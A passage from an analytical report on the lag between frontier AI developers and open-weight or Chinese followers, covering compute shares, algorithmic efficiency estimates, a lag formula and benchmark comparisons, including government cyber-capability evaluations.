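| MiniMax | China | MiniMax-M3 | 147.8 |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 |

Most of these scores are uncertain by two or three points either way, so the order of companies with similar scores means little. The highest score has been rising by about 14 points a year, which puts Moonshot roughly four months behind the leader and most of the others no more than nine months behind. Mistral, the only European company here, had just reached the level of o1, a model from December 2024.

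The middle of the table fits poorly with Ho's argument. Google, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX) are three of the five developers with the most computing in the world, and in August all three were behind Moonshot and Alibaba. Google's last big model was six months old by then, and the company has since moved on to Gemini 4. But age doesn't explain why Grok 4 scored lower than GPT-5, which OpenAI released only a month later. xAI trained Grok 4 with perhaps 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and OpenAI used about an eighth of that for GPT-5, although both estimates are speculative.

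Suppose efficiency improves fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, and each developer's computing triples. Effective computing then grows twelvefold a year, so by rough arithmetic a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing and equally good methods should be about 11 months behind. Moonshot was about four months behind. It may have more than a tenth of the leaders' computing, it may have gained a lot from distillation, or the benchmarks may overstate its performance. Whichever it is, the tenfold gap sets the best followers back less than Ho's argument would suggest.

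Other rankings put the followers closer still. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from March 2026, based on people's votes between pairs of answers. Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of it, and Alibaba had 1,449. Under the rating formula, the 54-point gap means voters would prefer Anthropic's answer to Alibaba's about 58% of the time.

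The closest a follower has come to the top was on Artificial Analysis's index. In September, according to figures reposted by The Code, Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place with 53 points, Meta had 48, and Zhipu and Moonshot had 44. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone could soon download, took second place in October and outranked every OpenAI model for a few weeks. In November, after the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI was in second place (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

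### Who has the computing

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1.00 million and xAI 0.62 million. These are middle estimates, and DeepMind's true figure could be between 1.0 and 2.5 million. The five estimates total about 6.1 million.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had about 16 million chips in operation, assuming new chips take three months to install. The five developers then used about 38% of the total. If installation takes six months, only 12 million chips were running, and the developers' share was about half. They therefore probably used less than half of the world's AI computing, but not by a safe margin.

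OpenAI and Anthropic together accounted for 15–20% of the world's AI computing power, and their share is growing. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. If the pair started with 20% and grew at OpenAI's rate while the world kept tripling each year, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch AI offers this only as a naive illustration, since the world already spends close to $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres and may not be able to keep raising that. For now, though, their lead is growing. Anthropic's spending on computing rose from $433 million in the whole of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Anthropic has also agreed to pay xAI, another of the five best-supplied developers, up to $15 billion a year to rent all of its first Colossus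 data centre and part of its second.

The same figures can support the opposite view. About ten million H100-equivalents were outside the five laboratories, and a newcomer could have matched OpenAI with roughly a sixth of them. It could have rented them, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with nearly all of their hardware. Spare computing can also run open models for anyone who wants them, which helps diffusion even if nobody new trains a leading model.

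But much of this computing isn't spare. Google and Meta use a lot of theirs to choose what people see in their feeds, and other companies need theirs for images, robotics or biology. Rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, so a newcomer would have to outbid the leaders in a tight market. Ownership is also more concentrated than use. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, so anyone who wanted to rent a million chips would probably have to rent them from one of these five companies.

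A newcomer would also need enough money to compete. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, or under 2% each on average. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* shows that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue rose from an annual rate of $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. The two companies can spend that revenue on computing to build better models, which bring in more revenue.

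The loop could still break, because OpenAI and Anthropic depended on investors to cover their shortfall. Together they were spending over $30 billion a year more than they took in, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits 80 billion but Anthropic and OpenAI take almost all of it*. AI revenue is also a poor guide to what a company like Alibaba can afford, since it can draw on its other businesses.

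### What the case supports

This evidence strongly supports the arrival claim. Eighteen records in a row went to three companies, and Moonshot's second place in October is the closest thing to an exception.

The evidence also favours the claim about entry costs, though less clearly. No developer with a small budget has taken the lead, but Meta and xAI have spent enormous sums without taking it either. Computing on this scale seems necessary for leading, but far from sufficient.

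The people making this case mostly concede that a few projects can't permanently keep advanced AI capabilities from others. Heim and Huang wrote that AI capabilities "will inevitably diffuse" and that export controls only buy time, which governments should use to build up defences.

Leverage depends on what the leaders can do before the others catch up, and a count of record holders doesn't measure that. The count does show that the United States government would have the leverage, because all three companies that have ever held the record answer to it. Most other governments would have to go through Washington to put pressure on them.

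## How capabilities can spread while the leaders stay ahead

The third position is that capabilities spread quickly while a few developers keep reaching new ones first. Its supporters attribute both to cheaper training, through the access and performance effects that Heim and Huang described. On this view, the main effect of diffusion has been that those who would have been shut out of new capabilities now get them later.

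Matching an older model can cost far less than training the original did. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later the programmer Andrej Karpathy could match it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical review from February 2026. By then OpenAI had models far beyond GPT-2, so this did not reduce its lead.

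### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the process with two functions. A developer invests i dollars in computing. Hardware turns the money into a number of operations, f_h(i), and the developer's algorithms turn those operations into performance, p:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here means something directly measurable, such as loss. Over time, chips deliver more operations per dollar and algorithms get more out of each operation, so any given investment produces a better model. This is the performance effect. The access effect is that a given level of performance requires less investment over time. The investment that used to achieve that level now exceeds it, and since performance falls gradually as spending falls, some smaller investment achieves exactly that level.

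The argument comes from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which made it about data. The paper found that algorithms able to learn from fewer examples would give big firms better models too, and that these firms often had more to gain from them. A 5% rise in user engagement, for example, is worth more to a company with more users. The paper therefore described as "only partially correct" the intuition that such algorithms would help small firms compete with the owners of huge datasets.

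They modelled efficiency gains in several ways, and the choice affects how much followers catch up. A gain can act as a multiplier, which leaves a tenfold gap unchanged, as in Ho's example. It can also act like giving every developer the same amount of extra data. If one developer has 100 units and another has 10, adding 20 to each leaves them with 120 and 30, and the gap shrinks to fourfold. Better algorithms mostly act like a multiplier, while open weights are closer to a fixed addition.

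Pilz and colleagues illustrate the two effects with three kinds of actor: a large investor trying to advance the frontier, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual with very little computing. In their example, "Capability X" appears once a model passes some level of performance, which nobody can reach at first. The large investor can reach it after one round of efficiency gains, the company after two, and the individual after three. By then the large investor has had two more rounds of gains and may have found another capability.

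The example assumes that nobody's investment changes, that everyone gets the same efficiency gains, and that actors can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax each assumption. Leaders have raised their spending much faster than others, which widens the gap. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. When a developer releases a model's weights, as Meta did with Llama 2 in 2023, the individual can use a model they couldn't yet train themselves. A state or criminal group could do the same by stealing a model.

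### How long the follower waits

Pilz and colleagues drew their curves without putting numbers on them. A simple formula gives a rough idea of the delay. Multiply a developer's computing by the efficiency with which it uses that computing, and call the result its effective resources. Suppose the leader has k times as much as the follower, and both totals grow g-fold a year. Going back L years divides the leader's total by g^L. The follower now has what the leader had L years ago if g^L = k, so

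L = ln k / ln g

Ho considers a gap of k = 10 typical. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026). If efficiency grows sixfold a year, g = 4 × 6 = 24 and the follower trails by about 8.7 months. Each further tenfold gap adds another 8.7 months, so a developer with a thousandth of the leader's resources would be about 26 months behind.

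Moonshot was only about four months behind in August. At g = 24, a four-month lag implies an effective gap of 24^(1/3), or about 2.9. If the real gap in computing is tenfold, then distillation, uncounted chips and benchmarks that overstate Moonshot's progress must together explain the remaining factor of about 3.5.

This rough estimate assumes that computing grows equally fast for both developers, that new methods reach both at once, and that capability depends only on effective resources. It also combines figures that don't quite match, since Ho's tenfold gap covers all of a developer's computing, while the fourfold growth covers only the largest training runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts that growth at fivefold, which would shorten the lag to about eight months.

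### How fast efficiency improves

Efficiency is the least certain input. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given performance had fallen. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) restates the result as a halving every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of a little under threefold a year, and threefold became the standard figure. The estimate covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

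Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated about sixfold. They first placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then separated the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute, which is hard because both rise together. To do this, they compared models within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA. Models in the same generation share data and methods, so differences in their capability show the effect of extra compute. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute.

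Among the best models, capability also rose by 0.297 units a year beyond what was due to compute. Getting the same improvement from compute alone would take exp(0.297/0.168), or about six times as much compute each year. But this estimate depends heavily on the model generation, and is fourfold with LLaMA 2 and twentyfold with LLaMA 3.1. With statistical error included, it ranges from no improvement to fiftyfold.

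A more direct method gives much higher figures. Researchers choose a benchmark score, find the models that reached it with the least compute at each date, and measure how fast the compute requirement falls. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median across score levels is about 16-fold a year. One weighted average is close to 60-fold, which *The Closing Window* (2026) uses as the top of its range. These are rates of "catch-up", the fall in the compute needed to reach a level that somebody has already reached. They include the effect of distillation, which Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to exclude.

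Critics objected that such figures start from wastefully trained models. If a developer makes up for mediocre methods with a huge amount of compute, the next model to match it looks like a breakthrough in efficiency. In a newsletter for Epoch AI, Anson Ho gives the extreme case of Grok 4 and GPT-5. He puts the saving in compute at fivefold in a month. At that pace, the compute needed would fall about 240 million-fold (5^12) in a year.

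The objection explains less than it first seemed to. Dropping the two models most open to it, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, lowers the weighted average from 57 to 44 and leaves the median at 16. Other biases remain. Newer models may suit the benchmarks better, and many now reason at length before answering, which moves some of the computation from training to use.

Ho's own best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the truth lies between twofold and fiftyfold. He has little confidence in any of the estimates, because few models have known training compute and the later stages of training are mostly missing from the data. One of his own papers also relied on the assumption that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, which he now calls "clearly false". Still, different approaches all suggest that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls several-fold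 a year. In one simple comparison, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scores far higher than GPT-3 on MMLU with the same training compute, which works out at two- to fivefold a year.

The table below puts these figures into the lag formula, with computing growing fourfold a year throughout.

| Efficiency gain per year | Source of the figure | g | Lag with a tenfold gap | Gap implied by a four-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
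| 3× | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 12 | 11.1 months | 2.3× |
| 6× | LLaMA comparison | 24 | 8.7 months | 2.9× |
| 10× | Ho's best guess | 40 | 7.5 months | 3.4× |
| 16× | Catch-up, median | 64 | 6.6 months | 4.0× |
| 60× | Catch-up, weighted average | 240 | 5.0 months | 6.2× |

The uncertainty about g matters less than it might seem, because the lag depends on the logarithm of g. Raising the efficiency gain from threefold to sixtyfold cuts the lag by only a little over half. The catch-up rate is arguably the right one to use for a follower, since it is trying to reach a level that the leader has already reached. The sixfold estimate overshoots Moonshot's lag by nearly five months, and the catch-up figures would account for two to four of those months.

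### Why four months can mean more than it used to

We can infer little about the gap in capability from a lag in months unless we know how fast the leader is improving. In Ho, Denain and colleagues' data, the best models improved by about 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a similar acceleration to the same month. Four months of progress therefore amounted to about 0.12 units before the change and 0.23 after it.

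Ho, Denain and colleagues also relate their scale to the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. By that relation, a leader four months ahead could once handle tasks about 1.5 times as long as its follower could. After the acceleration, a leader with the same four-month lead could handle tasks about 2.3 times as long.

Progress may have sped up again since. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss, measured on text from its own codebase, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. If the gap in effective resources stayed the same, faster progress would shorten a follower's lag. A follower that remains four months behind through an acceleration is therefore falling further behind in effective resources.

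### Gains that grow with scale

So far we have assumed that a new method improves every developer's efficiency by the same multiple, but some methods help more when a developer has more computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token, might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP.

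By those numbers, each tenfold increase in computing makes the method about 1.3 times as valuable. A tenfold gap in computing then acts like a thirteenfold gap, and the lag grows from 8.7 months to about 9.7. One such method adds little to the lag, but several together could add substantially more.

The best evidence that real methods behave like this comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models with old and new methods and compared how much compute each needed. The biggest change was the switch from LSTMs, the usual design before 2017, to Transformers. For an easy target, the Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM, and for a harder one, 29 times less.

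Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets of about 10^22 FLOP gives a 352-fold gain from the switch. A better rule for balancing model size against training data multiplies that by 3.7, and the other innovations together multiply it by only 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give over ten years. Most of the progress came from two published ideas that anyone could use, but only developers with large compute budgets got the full benefit.

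Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues had to extrapolate a long way, from models with fewer than 30 million parameters. They also didn't test the effect of better data, which may be large. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) credit data with a 12-fold gain from 2019 to 2025 and model design with a 3.7-fold gain, both at 10^19 FLOP. Some of the best datasets are public, so small developers should find it easier to benefit from this kind of progress.

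If scale-dependence does explain most of the measured gains, a follower can't rely on efficiency alone. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which better algorithms help only developers with enough computing to exploit them. In that case, a developer that stopped adding computing would eventually stop improving, however good its algorithms became. That makes the entry-cost claim stronger than the GPT-2 example suggests, because the low cost of training an old model is weak evidence of what a new one would cost to train.

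### Ceilings and secrets

The model would no longer hold if useful capability had a ceiling, and followers would benefit. Once a task is nearly solved, the performance effect gives the leader nothing more, but the access effect continues and everyone else catches up. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so nobody has a meaningful lead at that task. The same could happen with a dangerous capability. If an AI model is good enough to help someone make a particular pathogen, it can still provide that help after others have built better models.

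Leaders can sometimes keep their position after their technical advantage has gone. Pilz and colleagues mention customers who have built their work around one company's products and would find it costly to switch. They also point out that in a contest such as financial trading or a lawsuit, being slightly better can be enough to win. On long agent tasks, the leaders have largely kept their technical advantage, since the closed models in Amazon's tests were still far ahead of the open ones.

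Secrecy would let the leaders pull further ahead, so the model's constant lag would no longer hold. Suppose the leader's efficiency grows sixfold a year and the follower's only threefold, while computing grows fourfold for both. The effective gap between them then doubles every year, and the lag grows by about 2.6 months a year instead of staying at 8.7 months.

Leaders try to keep secrets. In 2019 OpenAI published GPT-2's architecture and training methods, but in 2023 it said almost nothing about GPT-4's. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could accelerate other developers.

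Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much such secrets contribute to performance. They compared 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025, and split the differences in their scores on a harder version of MMLU into the effects of training compute, progress shared across developers, the developer and the individual model. Shared progress made compute 7.5 times more effective between early 2023 and late 2024, or a little over threefold a year. Among the best models, though, 80–90% of performance came from compute.

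Developers differed in efficiency by up to 61-fold, but mainly in small models. Microsoft, the most efficient, trained its small Phi models partly on synthetic data. Some of its efficiency advantage may have come from stronger models' output, because Mertens and colleagues counted only the compute used to train each model itself.

Their data end in March 2025, and the balance may have changed since. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Meta and xAI have failed to lead despite their enormous computing budgets, which also suggests that algorithmic progress has mattered more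 than computing power.

If methods now matter more than the size of the final training run, the leaders lose more when a method leaks and have more reason to keep it secret. A follower that is still only four months behind has either learned those methods or found another way to get similar results.

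## How far behind the followers are

The four-month lag in the last section comes from a single index, and other measurements differ. Soon after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the blogger scaling01 calculated that the model was about six weeks behind the American leaders on one popular index and about five months behind on another (*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). Most of the disagreement comes from which tests people use and how they calculate the lag.

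### Counting the days

Raschka uses the simplest method. He takes an open model's score on a fixed index, finds the first released closed model that scored at least as high, and counts the days since that model came out. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the calculation goes like this:

1. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337.
2. The first closed model to reach 337 was Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026.
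3. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so the lag at release was 64 days.
4. On 3 December Kimi was still the best open model, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

The third step depends on what counts as a release. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, when it was 52 days behind. Kimi K3 was 84 days behind when Moonshot announced it on 16 July and 95 days behind when the weights came out. The earlier date matters to a paying customer, and the later one to someone who wants to retrain the model to remove its refusals.

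The fourth step shows that a follower's lag is smallest on release day and then grows by a day every day until the next open release. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release, and K3.1 Pro replaced it 100 days later. If no other open model overtook it in between, the lag rose to 195 days before dropping to 64, and averaged about 145 days over that period. Averaging over the calendar therefore gives a lag of nearly five months, compared with two or three months when only release-day lags are counted.

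Kimi is 31 points behind the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 368, and Raschka counts that gap as 93 days. Amazon's Ergo scores 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days before 3 December. Ergo is therefore 14 points and 84 days further behind than Kimi. Days and points don't convert at a fixed rate because the best closed score rises in steps, when a company releases a new model.

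A follower's score usually falls between those of two successive leading closed models. Raschka counts from the release of the model just above it, which gives a shorter lag than counting from the one just below. For Kimi K3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), scaling01 got 4.4 months by the first method, 5.3 by the second, and 6.1 by fitting smooth lines through all the record-setting models. Cloutier and colleagues found that leading closed models came out every 213 days on average in 2022–2024, and every 51 days since OpenAI and Anthropic pulled ahead with agents. Because of the longer gaps, lags from the early years could easily be off by several months.

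### Epoch AI's averages

Epoch AI found that open models were 3.5 months behind on average between January 2023 and October 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap in ECI score was 7 points (0 to 14). For January to May 2026, Epoch AI put the lag at four months and the gap at 8 points (7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

For the 2026 figure, Epoch AI took the best open model on each day and looked for the latest date on which the record among closed models was not significantly better. To allow for noise, it resampled the benchmark scores many times and recalculated the index each time. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations, which is a generous test. Requiring the open model to have the higher score raises the lag from four months to six.

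Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. The 14-month lag dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched GPT-4. For this comparison, Epoch AI treated two models as equal if they were within one ECI point of each other. The comparison also leaves out Meta, whose Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model for several weeks in 2024. That helped shorten the average lag for open models but not for Chinese ones. The distinction between open and Chinese models matters less now, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open.

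### Tests the developers have not seen

Epoch AI thinks its four-month estimate of the lag may be too low, partly because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. A developer can raise a model's score on a public test by building practice tasks that closely resemble it and training the model on them. The score then overstates how well the model does on work that has no public test.

We can estimate the size of this effect by measuring the lag separately on nine public and eight private benchmarks. The lag is the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model passing the same score. By this measure, open models in the first half of 2026 were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

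Tuning may not explain the whole difference. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions private, and a badly configured host can lower a model's scores. OpenAI also had access to problems from FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which may have helped its models reach some scores early. Both would make the gap on private benchmarks look larger than it is.

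The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) avoided the hosting problem when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 by running the model on cloud hardware it controlled. It also checked that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the model was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI (2026) committed to its list of tests in advance and found the model about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old.

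The table shows some of the scores, as percentages. Developers can see the first three tests. CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private, and only a few outsiders may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 questions CAISI used.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science, public) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics, public) | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
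| PortBench (software, private) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private) | 46 | 63 | 79 |

To combine such results, CAISI borrows a method from exam design. It gives each model i a capability θᵢ and each question j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the chance of a correct answer is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

It then picks the values that best fit all the results and rescales them so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 came out at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds (10^(460/400)). On a task that DeepSeek would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. The gap is much bigger than it appears from the public scores.

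CAISI's weighting probably lengthens the lag somewhat. It gives equal weight to five fields, and abstract reasoning is one of them, so a fifth of the result depends on ARC-AGI-2 alone. But PortBench shows much the same weakness, and CAISI found it again in Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which came out in June. Zhipu placed that model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding. On PortBench, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it scored 42% against 61% for Opus 4.8. (Z.ai is Zhipu's newer name.)

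### Hacking and long tasks

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the lag in hacking ability in two ways. First, it gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Then it had models attack simulated company networks. Fully breaking into one of these, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

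AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag could be a little shorter. In October Epoch AI reported a similar lag for GLM-5.3 of six to seven months on hacking. It also found a lag of about seven months on a very different skill, working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture.

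Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, ahead of GLM-5.2 at step 11 but well behind the best American models at step 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. On a second test, models had to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the best models achieved this for 20 of the flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none.

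METR's time horizons would be a good check on these results. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a human. METR found that DeepSeek's models from mid-2025 were at about the level of frontier models from late 2024, so they were at least half a year behind. More recent results are scarce. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR skips some releases for lack of capacity, and in April 2026 the dataset for its current set of tasks included no Chinese models.

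The blog post *Some (over) simplified explanation to the METR anthropic article* discusses that gap in the data and argues from METR's older data that a Chinese model can match a Western one by trying twice, and still cost less. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n, so two attempts turn a 50% chance into 75%. The price difference makes this matter in practice, since AISI paid about $85 for one long network attack with Opus 4.5 and estimated $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the user has to be able to tell which attempt worked, and repetition helps little when p is close to zero. Kimi K3's 0 out of 41 suggests that p was close to zero for arbitrary code execution.

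### One model, seven lags

Many people have tested GLM-5.2, so its results show how much the measured lag depends on the test. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that it topped a global ranking for agentic coding in June. Each lag below is the time from the release of the matching closed model to the release of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026.

| Test | Roughly level with | Lag |
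|---|---|---|
| Global ranking for agentic coding | No model above it | None |
| Zhipu's own claim for coding | Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 3 weeks to 2 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, all fields | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues, agent tasks | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

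The lower rows of this table matter more for the few-projects picture because they cover broad ability and long unsupervised tasks. The top rows are a reasonable guide for a buyer who wants help with everyday coding. The shortest lag claimed for overall coding ability came from the developer, which is a reason to treat it with some caution.

Kimi K3's two lags differ so much for a similar reason. It was only about six weeks behind on Artificial Analysis's index, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. The ECI instead estimates how hard each benchmark is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. Moonshot's own list of benchmarks was more selective still. Of the 35 on it, 24 tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested hacking, biology or very long documents.

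### Percentages and forecasts

Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, found that Chinese models scored 10–15% lower than American ones on average over the year to mid-2026, with the gap narrowing to 9% in May and 6% in June. By October it was around 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

These percentage gaps can shrink simply because leaders and followers are both nearing the maximum score. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-5.5 scored 96% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 90%, a difference of only six points, but DeepSeek made two and a half times as many mistakes. On a harder test, the same two models were 34 points apart. We therefore can't infer from a 3% gap how many months behind a follower is.

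The lags given so far measure how long ago the leaders were at the follower's current level. For planning, people usually want to know when a follower will match today's best model, which can take longer. In July scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was 5.5 ECI points short of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced to a limited group of users on 7 April. At Moonshot's recent rate of 13.8 points a year, closing that gap would take nearly five more months. Three months had already passed since the announcement, so the total lag would be about eight months. The fitted trend for Moonshot gave 8.6 months, and the range across Moonshot and Zhipu was 6.6 to 12.5 months.

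That forecast may have been slightly too pessimistic. Mythos Preview was about as capable as Claude Fable 5, by scaling01's estimate, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 on Raschka's index by 23 October, six and a half months after Mythos Preview appeared. But the two indexes measure different things, and Kimi models have tended to do better on Artificial Analysis's scores than on the ECI.

### Is the gap widening?

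The strongest case that the gap is closing is the finding by Cloutier and colleagues that catch-up time has roughly halved with each new era. Their eras are early scaling, reasoning and agents, each with its own tests, and they time how long open models took to match the closed model that started the era. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from March 2023, kept its lead over open models for nearly 17 months. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, kept its lead for 8.5 months, and Claude Opus 4.5 for 4.8. (GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, lasted six months.)

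The apparent halving of the catch-up time in each era rests on only three starting points, and it depends on which ones we choose. DeepSeek V3 almost matched GPT-4o about seven months after GPT-4o came out, so open models were already catching up faster by the end of the first era. The catch-up time in the second era also depends on which tests we use. On Cloutier and colleagues' selection, DeepSeek's R1 was 12 points short of o1-preview in January 2025, and an updated version closed the gap only in May. On Raschka's index, R1 matched o1-preview as soon as it was released, 130 days after o1-preview. If we use that figure of 4.3 months for the second era instead of 8.5, the catch-up time rises in the third era.

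AISI's hacking results also point to a narrower gap. Open models were six to ten months behind for most of 2025 and four to seven months behind in mid-2026. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the best Chinese model at its release in November 2025, though still behind the American leaders. It later estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind overall in April 2026 and GLM-5.2 about six months behind in June.

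When Kimi K3 appeared, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that a lead of six to twelve months might have disappeared. But AISI had already warned that the narrower gap it reported didn't show whether open models could repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. The Chrome test showed that Kimi K3 had not repeated that jump.

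Some evidence suggests that the gap has widened. On the 17 public and private benchmarks, it was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and had grown by the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's average rose from 3.5 months to four, but that rise is well within the margin of error, and Epoch AI changed its averaging method in between. In November, Ahmed (2026) forecast in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind, citing export controls, the state of China's own chips and a crackdown on distillation.

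Those pressures are real, but they haven't yet shown up in the released models. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64 days in November was the shortest release-day lag of the five that Raschka reports. The next shortest was Llama 3.1's 71 days in July 2024, so his figures don't show steady narrowing. Extrapolation doesn't settle the matter. When scaling01 extended the trends, Chinese models overtook American ones in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis's index but never overtook them on the ECI.

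The lag in months has shown no clear trend since early 2025. It differs more between tests than it has changed over time, and the gap between one open release and the next can move the figure by three months. But a steady lag now covers more progress than it used to. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind, and thought this was fewer months than before but that "the months are denser now".

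### What the lag shows about arrival and exclusion

The best American model leads every broad index, which supports the arrival claim. The claim is less secure for single skills. GLM-5.2 led a coding ranking, and Kimi K3 came first in a web design contest, ahead of Claude Fable 5. An open model can also draw level overall when the closed laboratories go a while without a major advance, as Llama 3.1 did in 2024, but it did not take the lead, and o1-mini soon ended the tie.

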